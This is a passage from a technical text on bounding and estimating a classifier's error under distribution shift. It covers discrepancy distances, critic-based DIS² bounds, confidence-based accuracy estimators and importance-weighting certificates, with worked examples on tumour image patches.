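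Breitholtz and Johansson computed Germain and colleagues' bound and three others on a digit task and a chest X-ray task. All four were above 100% at first. Much of the excess came from a penalty for how far training moves the network's weights from a reference point. Using part of the training data to set that point made some of the bounds non-vacuous, and Germain and colleagues' bound was the tightest on both tasks. But it was the only one that needed target labels, which Breitholtz and Johansson supplied. A developer without those labels could not have computed it, and the unobservable term could dominate it.

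### Other losses

The argument also works for losses other than 0-1 loss. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replace the share of disagreements on the source with L_P(g, g′), the average loss between the outputs of g and g′ on source inputs, and the share on the target with L_Q(g, g′), the same average on target inputs. The discrepancy distance, disc(P, Q), is the largest value of |L_P(g, g′) − L_Q(g, g′)| over pairs g, g′ in H. For 0-1 loss, it is half the HΔH-divergence.

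Let p* be the best predictor in H on the source and q* the best on the target. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(q*) + L_P(f, p*) + disc(P, Q) + L_P(p*, q*)

Subtracting R_Q(q*) from both sides bounds the excess risk. In the example with a and b, f, p* and q* are the same classifier under covariate shift, so the bound on the target risk is 0.23 + 0.24 = 0.47, compared with 0.87 before. Under label shift, the best target classifier is "always tumour", with an error of 0.10. It disagrees with p* on 40% of the source, so the bound on the target risk is 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.74, barely better than 0.76. Neither inequality is always tighter, and finding q* requires target labels, as λ does.

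Absolute error meets both conditions on the loss. Squared error violates the triangle inequality, since the loss between 0 and 2 is 4, while the losses from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2. But the discrepancy for squared error is easy to compute for linear predictors. If the weight vectors have length at most 1, the discrepancy is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between two matrices, the average products of pairs of features under the source and under the target. With one feature whose average square rises from 0.25 under the source to 0.30 under the target, the discrepancy is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

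Mansour and colleagues use the discrepancy to compare a predictor trained on the source with the one the same algorithm would learn from labelled target data. For algorithms such as kernel ridge regression, they bound the difference between the two predictors' losses at every input. The simplest version assumes that the class contains the true target rule and that this rule gives the source sample's labels. For squared error, they drop both assumptions but add a term that depends on how well q* fits the true labels of both samples, so computing it requires target labels.

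### Training features to look alike

The inequality suggests a way to adapt a network. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, from which a classifier learns to predict the source labels. A second network learns to distinguish source features from target features, while the extractor learns to make them indistinguishable. If training succeeds, the source risk and the divergence are both small. However, λ now depends on the best classifier that uses these features, and training can raise λ undetected.

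*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 is right on every source and target input, so λ is 0.

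If the extractor now adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, and no test can tell them apart. But label 1 belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Any classifier is therefore wrong at each point in exactly one of the two distributions, so its two errors add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input. For classifiers that output 1 on an interval, this extractor lowers half the divergence from 1 to 0 and raises λ from 0 to 1. The full bound is vacuous before and after, but the part that the developer can measure falls to zero.

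Different class frequencies cause the same problem in less contrived cases. Suppose tumours make up 50% of source patches and 90% of target patches. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them outputs "tumour" equally often in both. In each domain, its error rate is at least the difference between how often it outputs "tumour" and how often tumours occur, so its source and target error rates add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this sum that also covers imperfectly aligned features, though for these frequencies it gives only about 7%.

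In their experiments on three sets of digit images with different class frequencies, target accuracy rose within the first 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, although other kinds of overtraining could produce the same curve. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites more direct evidence from earlier researchers, who found a much higher joint error on features trained in this way than on those of an ordinary pre-trained network.

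Zhao and colleagues also propose a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. They state it for any class H, but it does not hold for every H. For example, if the source has only odd points, the target has only even points, and both label odd points 0 and even points 1, then the classifier that always outputs 0 has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1, but the bound on its target error is about 0.001. The bound needs the labelling rules to be in or near H, a condition that *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) includes in its own bound without λ.

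Reweighting the source examples to reduce the discrepancy carries a similar risk. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the new weights can increase λ by an arbitrary amount. Reweighting did work in a simulation by Mansour and colleagues, where it moved a badly placed cut-off and sharply reduced the target error.

### Tighter and more computable versions

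The second step of the proof uses only the pair f and h*, so pairs that leave out f are unnecessary. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) keeps f fixed and takes the largest value of D_Q(f, g) − D_P(f, g) over the other classifiers g. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the original discrepancy is hard to compute in general, and give the first efficient tests for the version with f fixed. The tests cover certain simple classes, such as linear classifiers, when the source inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian.

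If H is a rich class, fixing f may barely reduce the disagreement term. H may contain a network that agrees with f on inputs that look like the source and disagrees with it on inputs that look like the target. If that network separates source from target inputs with 95% accuracy, the term still has a value of 0.90.

Stavropoulos tightens the bound by merging the source risk and the discrepancy into one term. Let S(f) be the largest value of D_Q(f, g) − R_P(g) over all g in H. By this definition, D_Q(f, h*) is at most R_P(h*) + S(f), and substituting this into the first step of the proof gives

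R_Q(f) ≤ S(f) + λ

Labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine S(f), which is never larger than R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q). In the example, the largest value comes from the predictor "always healthy", which disagrees with f on 84% of the target and has a source error of 0.50. S(f) is therefore 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34, and the bound falls by 0.10.

Training for a small S can reduce the bound further, but may require a randomised predictor. One that outputs "tumour" with probability 75% on a and 12.5% on b matches the source label frequencies and has S = 0.15. Its bound is lower, but it makes more mistakes than the original classifier:

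| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier: actual error | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Bound of Ben-David and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Bound of Mansour and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Bound of Stavropoulos | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Randomised predictor: actual error | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Bound of Stavropoulos | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Computing any of these bounds requires target labels, which the developer does not have, and recent work has not removed this obstacle. *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives less weight to unreliable samples when it measures the shift, but its bound on target risk still assumes that λ is small. Rosenfeld and Garg's original bound uses a critic trained to disagree with one model and has no λ. However, *ODD* (2025) shows that λ reappears in the bound when no single labelling rule is right on both distributions.

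## Bounds from a critic trained to disagree with one model

Rosenfeld and Garg's method, DIS² (for "disagreement discrepancy"), needs only labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. The developer trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. If the critic's labels were the true ones, the model would be much less accurate on the target than on the source. The bound assumes that the model's actual drop in accuracy from source to target is no larger than the drop measured with the critic's labels.

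### The identity and the assumption

For a model f and a critic g, the disagreement discrepancy is the rise in their disagreement from source to target:

Δ(f, g) = D_Q(f, g) − D_P(f, g)

Suppose a single rule y* gives the correct label of every input in both distributions. The model's error rate is then its rate of disagreement with y*, so

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f, y*)

This is an identity because Δ(f, y*) is the risk gap. The developer cannot compute Δ(f, y*) without knowing y* on the target. But if Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, g), then R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + Δ(f, g), and the developer can estimate both terms on the right.

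If the class of critics is rich enough, the critic should make the model look worse than the true labels do, because the developer chooses it for that purpose. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that nobody chooses the true labels this way. If somebody did, we would see classifiers with a target accuracy of exactly 0%. If y* belongs to the class, the best critic satisfies the assumption automatically. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear classifiers on the network's last-layer features or on its logits, the per-class scores from which the network picks its answer. They cite earlier evidence that linear classifiers on such features can be accurate even under large shifts.

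In the example of patches with crowded or sparse nuclei, the worst critic is "always healthy". It disagrees with the classifier on every patch with crowded nuclei. These patches make up 60% of the source and 84% of the target, so Δ is 0.24 and the bound is 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44. This is above the true error under both covariate shift (0.23) and label shift (0.12), and it is lower than every bound in the previous table.

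The assumption can fail in the same example where Zhao and colleagues' bound failed, in which odd points have label 0, even points have label 1 and the model always outputs 0. No critic with a single threshold can closely approximate labels that alternate between neighbouring points, so the bound is about 0.1%, but the true error is 100%.

### The bound for finite samples

The developer measures the source error and the two disagreement rates on n_P source examples and n_Q target inputs that played no part in training the model or the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg's theorem states that, under the assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

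R_Q(f) ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(f, g) + √( (n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q) )

In the proof, the measured part of the bound is an average over source examples plus an average over target inputs. A source example counts +1 if the model is wrong and the critic agrees with it, −1 if the model is right and the critic disagrees, and 0 otherwise. A target input counts 1 if the two disagree and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sum of the two averages can fall below its expected value. The inequality squares the range of the values, which is 2 for source examples and 1 for target inputs, so the 4 comes from the source examples.

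With 5,000 source examples, 5,000 target examples and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is 0.048. The corresponding margin for the HΔH-divergence on 5,000 Amazon reviews was 9.7. That margin has to cover every pair of classifiers in the class, whereas DIS² measures one critic on fresh data. But the DIS² assumption has to hold for the critic that training found, which may not be the best one in the class.

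Rosenfeld and Garg train several critics and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. This choice can only raise the bound, whereas selecting on test data usually makes a result look too good. The bound remains sound if any one of the critics satisfies the assumption.

### Training the critic

Gradient-based training cannot work directly with a count of disagreements, so it needs a smooth substitute. On source inputs, Rosenfeld and Garg use the standard cross-entropy loss with the model's predictions as the labels. On target inputs, let s be the critic's score for the class the model predicted and m the average of its scores for the other classes. The disagreement loss is

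log₂(1 + e^(s − m))

The new loss is close to 0 when s is far below m, and at least 1 whenever the critic agrees with the model. It is convex in the scores, which makes it easier to minimise. An earlier method used negative cross-entropy, which has no lower limit, so a critic can achieve a very low loss by disagreeing strongly on a few inputs and agreeing on the rest. Critics trained with negative cross-entropy reached an average discrepancy of 0.17 on held-out data, while those trained with the new loss reached 0.33.

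Giving the critic all the features instead of the logits makes the assumption more plausible but raises the bound, because the critic can exploit more differences between the hospitals. Logits keep mainly what the network uses for its answer. If the tumour network ignores a scanner's tint, the tint may barely affect the logits, and a critic that is given only logits can then hardly use it.

### Estimators that need no target labels

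Rosenfeld and Garg compared DIS² with four estimators, all based on the model's confidence.

- **Average confidence**, the starting point for MOVAL, takes the model's mean confidence in its own answers as its accuracy. In the example with a and b, a calibrated classifier is 75% confident on a and 87.5% on b, which gives an estimated target error of 0.23. This is exactly right under covariate shift and wrong under label shift.
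- **Difference of confidences** adds the drop in average confidence from source to target to the measured source error. Any overconfidence that is the same on both distributions cancels out.
- **Average thresholded confidence (ATC)**, by Garg and colleagues, sets a threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error. The share of target inputs below the same threshold is the estimated target error. In their tests it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.
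- **Confidence optimal transport** matches the predicted probabilities on the target to the true labels of source examples, at the smallest possible total distance. The average distance gives the estimated error. Since the labels come from the source, the method works best when the class frequencies have not changed.

These estimators can only detect mistakes that lower the model's confidence. If 40% of mistakes leave confidence unchanged, the estimated error would be 6% when the true error is 10%, and 30% when the true error is 50%. The gap grows from 4 points to 20, which would explain why these estimators overestimate accuracy most when it is low.

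Another approach compares several models with each other. On many shifts, the target accuracy of different networks is close to a linear function of their source accuracy, after both are transformed by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the developer can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy. If the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −0.3, a source accuracy of 95% gives an estimated target accuracy of Φ(0.8 × 1.645 − 0.3), or about 85%.

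The developer can check without labels whether the agreement rates form a line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that they do not for the tumour data in Camelyon17, so the method gives no estimate there. Copies of a large pre-trained model that are only lightly fine-tuned tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree too much on the target and the method predicts almost no drop in accuracy. Starting each copy's final layer from different random values largely fixed this. On corrupted images, it gave estimates with an average percentage error of 14.6%, compared with 37.0% when the copies differed only in the order of their training data.

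Measuring agreement also fails to detect mistakes that all the models share. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement scores can rise while predictions are consistently wrong.

### Tests on image benchmarks

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS² on 11 image datasets, including Camelyon17, satellite photographs and drawings of everyday objects, with δ = 0.01. These are the results for models whose training did not try to make source and target features look alike:

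| Method | Share of cases where true error did not exceed the prediction | Mean absolute error | Average shortfall when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0% | 0.109 | 0.119 |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 0.106 | 0.124 |
| ATC | 28.9% | 0.067 | 0.082 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 25.5% | 0.070 | 0.086 |
| DIS², features | 100% | 0.281 | none |
| DIS², logits | 98.9% | 0.149 | 0.001 |
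| DIS², logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 0.089 | 0.077 |

An estimator that was too high as often as too low would score about 50% in the first column, so all four estimators were clearly optimistic. The DIS² bound with logits almost always held, but its predictions were more than twice as far from the truth as ATC's.

Rosenfeld and Garg also tried adding a safety margin to ATC, choosing the margin on ten datasets and testing it on the eleventh. With a margin meant to cover 95% of cases, ATC covered 94.4% with a mean absolute error of 0.150, which is close to DIS². But in the cases it missed, ATC was too optimistic by 8.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 for DIS². A margin meant to cover 99% of cases covered 97.8% and roughly doubled the mean error to 0.309.

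The 98.9% corresponds to one failure in 90 cases, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The cases come from only 11 datasets, and many share a source or a target, so they are not independent. The last row of the table shows that without the sampling term, the bound failed in about a quarter of cases, by 7.7 points on average. Part of this is noise, because a few targets were as small as 68 images, for which the sampling term is at least 0.18. But the term may also have compensated for critics that were not pessimistic enough. If so, failures would become more common with larger samples, as the term shrinks. Rosenfeld and Garg attribute the failures to unlucky samples rather than to the shifts themselves.

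### Features trained to hide the shift

When training did try to make source and target features look alike (known as domain-adversarial training), DIS² with logits held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted that it would be less reliable here. Any critic can serve as a test for which distribution an input came from: answer "source" if the critic agrees with the model and "target" if it disagrees. With equal numbers of source and target inputs, the accuracy of this test is

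½ (1 − D_P(f, g)) + ½ D_Q(f, g) = (1 + Δ(f, g)) / 2

If training has made the features so similar that no such test is more than 55% accurate, no critic's discrepancy can exceed 0.10. The bound is then at most 10 points above the source error, before the sampling term, even if the true error has risen by 50 points. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, where the aligned features had opposite labels in the source and target, the discrepancy would be zero and the true error would be 100%.

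The estimators also did worse on these models. ATC predicted a high enough error in only 13% of cases. When DIS² failed, it underestimated the error by 4.8 points on average, compared with 9.7 for ATC. A developer who wants to use DIS² can avoid the problem by not training the model on target data.

### What "almost provable" means

By the identity, assuming that Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, g) is the same as assuming that R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + Δ(f, g). The assumption is therefore the conclusion without the sampling term, as Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge. A sceptic could reasonably say that the theorem proves very little. The argument for trusting the bound is informal. A critic trained to make the model look bad should give a larger Δ than the true labels, which were not chosen for that purpose.

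This argument assumes that the labelling rule stays the same. If the new hospital codes tumour as 0 and healthy as 1, the inequality might still hold, but there is no longer a reason to expect it to.

The equivalence does make the assumption testable once target labels arrive. If the measured target error is below the measured source error plus the measured discrepancy by at least

√( 2(n_P + n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (n_P n_Q) )

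then the assumption holds, except with probability δ. Rosenfeld and Garg set δ to one in a million, for which the required gap is 0.105 with 5,000 examples on each side. Among targets with at least 500 examples, they confirmed the assumption in 55.7% of cases with features and 25.7% with logits. The remaining cases are undecided, since a tight bound cannot pass this test even when it is valid.

A hospital with these labels can bound its target risk directly, without DIS². The test can build a useful track record across hospitals, but that record doesn't guarantee that the assumption will hold at the next one. The estimators have the same weakness, but the condition behind DIS² is explicit, so Rosenfeld and Garg could identify domain-adversarial training as a likely failure case before running the experiment.

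### Later attempts to correct the critic

Two papers from 2025 find opposite faults with the critic. *ODD* argues that it is too pessimistic where source and target overlap. There, the source loss favors agreement with the model and the target loss favors disagreement, so the critic disagrees more than necessary. *ODD* proposes training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and giving less weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. With logits, this cut the mean absolute error from 0.153 to 0.119, but the share of cases where the bound held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, well below the 99% guarantee at δ = 0.01.

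The tighter bound also assumes that the model's errors in the overlapping region contribute no more to target risk than to source risk. Covariate shift does not guarantee this. In the example with a and b, both values are common in both distributions, so everything overlaps. The theorem in *ODD* would give a bound of 0.20 plus the sampling term, which with enough data is below the true error of 0.23 under covariate shift.

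Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the critic can underestimate the discrepancy when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree with the model on every input that is more common in the target than in the source. But with ten classes, the critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss still agrees with the model on inputs up to 1.8 times as common in the target. The bound may then be too low. The problem does not arise with two classes, so it does not affect the tumour network.

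They replace the disagreement loss with −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic assigns to the model's answer. Training the critic with this loss produced a larger discrepancy than the original loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shifts and models. For domain-adversarial models, the number of failed bounds fell from 13 to 6. However, with either loss, the bounds failed more often than guaranteed when δ was small, which contradicts Rosenfeld and Garg's original finding.

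A larger discrepancy also raises the bound. On blurred images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the true error was 35.5%. The bound was 93.5% with the original loss and 100% with the new one.

Marchant and colleagues also tested a target chosen to defeat the bound. They changed each pixel of the target images by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, so that the model would be wrong while the critic still agreed with it. On Entity-13, a 13-class dataset, changing half of the images this way raised the true error to 69.7%, but the bounds were only 44.9% with the original loss and 47.0% with the new one. A better loss does not help much because the attack breaks the assumption that the truth is less damaging than the critic. DIS² is therefore unsuitable where an adversary can alter the inputs.

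### Language models

The tests in *ODD* include one language task, classifying online comments, but the paper leaves large language models to future work. A critic for free text would need a new definition of disagreement, because two answers can be worded differently but mean the same thing.

So far, work on language models has mostly produced estimates rather than guarantees. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) trains a predictor on a few labelled benchmarks to judge correctness from the uncertainty in a model's output, then uses it to estimate accuracy on unseen science and mathematics benchmarks. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method with a guarantee, but notes that the guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. The method still worked fairly well when the language changed, with a calibration error of 0.08 compared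 with 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. A variant that relied on token probabilities did well without a shift, but did worse than the raw probabilities when the shift was from one set of mathematics problems to another.

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) notes that another common approach is to have a language model judge the answers. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the developer has checked it on a set where 75% of answers were correct. On that set, about 93% of approved answers and 27% of rejected ones were correct. If the judge approves 55% of answers on a new set, applying the percentages from the first set gives an estimated accuracy of 63%. But if the judge still approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the accuracy t must satisfy 0.9t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.55, so it is 50%.

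*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that most existing estimators become biased when accuracy changes in this way, while the correction based on approval rates stays unbiased. The correction again assumes label shift, with "correct" and "wrong" as the two classes. It fails if the new wrong answers are more persuasive than the old ones, and we cannot tell whether they are from the judge's verdicts alone.

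## Bounds from density ratios

Covariate shift is an assumption about target labels, so unlabelled data cannot confirm it. If it holds and the inputs overlap, the target risk is exactly the source risk with each example weighted by its density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the input x under the source and the target. This formula does not require a joint error or a critic.

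The target risk is the sum of q(x) · p(y | x) · L(f(x), y) over all inputs and labels, where L is the loss. Covariate shift lets us use the source's p(y | x) in this sum. Overlap lets us replace q(x) with w(x) · p(x). The result is an average over the source:

R_Q(f) = E_P[ w(x) · L(f(x), y) ]

In the example of patches with crowded nuclei (a) or sparse nuclei (b), crowded patches rise from 60% of the source to 84% of the target, and sparse patches fall from 40% to 16%. The weights are 0.84/0.60 = 1.4 for a and 0.16/0.40 = 0.4 for b. Misclassified patches of types a and b make up 15% and 5% of the source, so the classifier's target error is 0.15 × 1.4 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.23, as before.

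Reweighting can make an estimate worse if covariate shift does not hold. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. When the service gained more inactive users, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) to within 0.01, while assuming no change was off by 0.12. When a software fault instead recorded zero activity for half the users, reweighting was off by 0.16 and assuming no change by only 0.09. Many users with zero recorded activity were now active, so the same input no longer implied the same risk of cancelling.

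### A cap on the density ratio

Replacing every weight with a cap B extends the earlier bound for a density ratio of at most 2:

R_Q(f) ≤ B · R_P(f)

This bound needs no target data, only a declared cap B on the density ratio. The tumour network has a source error of 3.4%, so a cap of 5 bounds its target error at 17%. The bound reaches 50%, the error rate of guessing, when B is about 15.

A cap of B can also be interpreted in terms of subgroups. If q(x) is never more than B · p(x), a share 1/B of the source is distributed exactly like the target. Conversely, any group of inputs that makes up at least 1/B of the source has a density ratio of at most B. A certificate with B = 5 therefore covers every subgroup that contains at least a fifth of the source, including subgroups not specified in advance. The factor B is needed because all the errors may fall in one subgroup. If the network's errors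 are all on one fifth of the patches, its error rate there is 17%.

The inequality does not require covariate shift if B bounds the joint density ratio of inputs and labels. The earlier limit of 6.8% under label shift is an example. When half the source patches contain tumour, changing the class frequencies can at most double the share of either class, so B is 2.

Under covariate shift, the bound is often loose, because the target distribution can put more weight on inputs where errors are common but cannot change the error rate at any given input. In the example with a and b, the classifier is wrong on 25% of patches with a and 12.5% of those with b. The worst target contains only a, so its error is 25%, while the bound with B = 2 is 40%.

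### The margin when the weights are known

A developer may know the weights exactly if the source sample over-represents some groups by design, for example by including older patients at three times their usual rate. The weighted error on the source sample then estimates the target risk without bias. Weighted losses range from 0 to B, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin B times as large as before:

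R_Q(f) ≤ weighted source error + B · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For B = 5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.076. Reducing it to 0.015 would take 25 times as many examples.

Most of this increase comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the largest possible value. Rejection sampling shows this, because it gives a smaller margin even though it discards about 80% of the data. It keeps each source example with probability w(x)/B, so the retained examples are distributed like the target. On average it keeps n/B examples, here 2,000, and Hoeffding's inequality for that many unweighted examples gives a margin of 0.034.

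Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, keep all the examples and use Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account. For a fixed predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_Q(f) ≤ weighted source error + 2B ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 E_P[w²] ln(1/δ) / n )

The mean squared weight, E_P[w²], is the same as the average weight on the target, so it is at most B and often much less. The bound is better still for accurate predictors, because the mean square of the weighted loss is at most B · R_Q(f). Substituting this for E_P[w²] and solving for R_Q(f) gives the last row of this table, which assumes a weighted error of 5% and the same B, n and δ:

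| Method | Bound on target error |
|---|---|
| Weighting, Hoeffding | 12.6% |
| Weighting, Bernstein with E_P[w²] = 2 | 9.4% |
| Rejection sampling, Hoeffding | 8.4% |
| Rejection sampling, exact binomial bound | 6.3% |
| Weighting, Bernstein with B · R_Q(f) | 6.9% |

Rejection sampling does well here because the retained losses are still 0 or 1, which permits the exact binomial bound. Weighted losses can take other values, so that bound no longer applies. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a statistical test that adapts to the variance of the weighted losses. In the paper's experiments on simulated fraud detection and on image classification, weighting was consistently less conservative than rejection sampling. The guarantee still requires accurate weights, as does weighted conformal prediction, which uses the same weights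 to build sets of possible labels.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is n / E_P[w²]. The square-root term in the bound is twice the Hoeffding margin for that many unweighted examples. In the example with a and b, E_P[w²] is 0.6 × 1.4² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 1.24, so 10,000 source examples give an effective sample size of about 8,100 target examples.

A more careful proof could not remove the dependence on the second moment. Cortes and colleagues prove that if the class contains a predictor that is always wrong, then, with at least a small constant probability, the weighted error of some predictor in the class differs from its expected value by at least √( (E_P[w²] − 1) / (4n) ).

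The largest weight matters much less than the second moment, E_P[w²]. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, give the example of a standard normal target and a normal source with variance 0.9. The density ratio grows without limit in the tails, so no cap B exists. But E_P[w²] is only 1.006, so 10,000 source examples give an effective sample size of about 9,940.

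For such unbounded weights, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every predictor in a class at once. Its margin shrinks as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). With E_P[w²] = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.31 even for a class of the lowest complexity. A certificate for one fixed predictor can have a smaller margin. It fails only if the weighted error is too low, and because weighted losses are never negative, their second moment is enough to bound the probability of that. The earlier bound therefore holds without the term in B, which leaves a margin of 0.043. However, someone still has to know or declare E_P[w²], because a sample can easily miss the rare inputs that make it large.

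### Many small shifts

Suppose each patient has 100 independent measurements, all normally distributed with variance 1, and the target mean is 0.3 higher than the source mean on each. A classifier that uses a single measurement can distinguish source from target with only 56% accuracy. For that measurement, E_P[w²] is e^(0.3²) = 1.094, which reduces the effective sample size by about 9%. Because the measurements are independent, a patient's weight is the product of the weights for each measurement, and its mean square is the product of their mean squares. For all 100 measurements, E_P[w²] is therefore e^(100 × 0.09) = e⁹, or about 8,100, so 10,000 source examples give an effective sample size of about one.

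The weighted error can then be badly misleading. The region that contains the 0.01% of the source with the highest density ratios contains about 24% of the target, so a predictor that is wrong only there has a target error of about 24%. On average, one of the 10,000 source examples falls in this region. With probability 37% none does, and the weighted error is zero. The certificate remains sound because its margin is about 2.7, but it is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

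A difference in spread can have the same effect. For two normal distributions, E_P[w²] is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues trained classifiers with exact weights on a two-dimensional task. The error fell quickly as the sample grew when the source was 0.75 times as wide as the target, but it was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples when the source was 0.3 times as wide.

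Practitioners often cap large weights at some value θ. This reduces the variance but leaves out a fraction 1 − E_P[min(w, θ)] of the target. A certificate must include this fraction, and counting all of it as errors gives a sound bound. In the example with 100 measurements, a cap of 50 leaves out about 45% of the target, so the bound is at least that large even for a perfect predictor.

### Overlap in high dimension

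When there are many features, a bounded density ratio forces the source and target means to be nearly equal, averaged over the features. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove this for treated and untreated patients in medical studies, and the same mathematics applies to source and target. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1 in the source, a density ratio of at most B limits the distance between the two vectors of means to √(B − 1). For B = 5, the distance is at most 2, so the average difference per feature is at most 0.2 with 100 features and 0.02 with 10,000.

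Strongly correlated features weaken this limit, because the shift can then lie along the few directions that contain most of the variation. The condition is even stricter for normal distributions, which must be identical if their density ratio has both a finite upper bound and a lower bound above zero.

Overlap also limits how well any classifier can distinguish source from target. If w ≤ B, any set of inputs is at most B times as likely under the target as under the source. If a classifier correctly identifies 95% of inputs from each distribution, B must be at least 0.95/0.05 = 19. For the tumour network, the bound B · R_P(f) is then at least 65%, which is worse than guessing. Unlabelled data can therefore refute a declared cap, up to sampling error. If a classifier fails to separate the hospitals, the cap could still be wrong, because a better classifier might succeed.

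Recording more about each patient makes this worse. For a certificate, a longer record makes it more plausible that the label probabilities given the record are the same at both hospitals, but it also makes the hospitals easier to tell apart. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same conflict in studies of treatments, where more background variables make it more plausible that the comparison is fair but less plausible that the groups overlap.

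A developer can avoid this problem by assuming that the density ratio depends only on a short summary of the input. If the new hospital differs only in the ages of its patients, and patients of the same age have the same distribution of images at both hospitals, then w is a ratio of age frequencies, regardless of the number of pixels. D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap in such a summary implies overlap in the full input. The developer has to defend the assumption that nothing else changed.

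### Estimated weights

Developers usually have to estimate the weights. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier outputs a probability s that an input comes from the target, the estimated weight for that input is s/(1 − s). Small errors in s become large errors in the weight when s is close to 1. For example, if the classifier outputs 95% where the correct probability is 98%, the estimated weight is 19 instead of 49.

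Let ŵ be the estimated weight, fixed before the developer looks at the labelled test sample. Since the loss is between 0 and 1,

R_Q(f) ≤ E_P[ ŵ(x) · L(f(x), y) ] + E_P|ŵ(x) − w(x)|

The test sample can bound the first term in the usual way. The second term depends on the true weights and cannot be estimated from the data without further assumptions. For example, in a variant of Urner's construction, the source is uniform over a very large number of inputs, and the target is either identical to it or uniform over an arbitrary half of them. Samples from the two cases look alike until inputs repeat, but the weights are all 1 in the first case and either 2 or 0 in the second. An estimate of ŵ = 1 everywhere has no error in the first case and an average error of 1 in the second, which makes the bound vacuous.

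The error becomes measurable if the developer divides the inputs into K cells in advance and assumes that the weight is constant within each cell, because the developer then needs to estimate only K frequencies under each distribution. Liu and colleagues prove a computable bound on the error for this case, but it is large. For one predictor, with ten cells, B = 5, a failure probability of 1% and 10,000 inputs from each distribution for estimating the weights, the bound is about 0.82. With a million inputs from each, it is about 0.08. The size of the bound helps explain why their procedure certified far fewer configurations with estimated weights than with exact ones.

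If the true weights vary within a cell, the estimate has a bias that cannot be detected from inputs alone. Liu and colleagues constructed cases where the weights rose and fell with the error rate inside a cell, and the procedure issued false certificates. They also prove that a known cap B cannot replace the assumption about cells when the certificate must cover both the error rate and the share of cases answered. For any sample size, there is a case that meets the requirements by a margin but that a valid procedure fails to certify at least half the time.

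### Excess risk and rates

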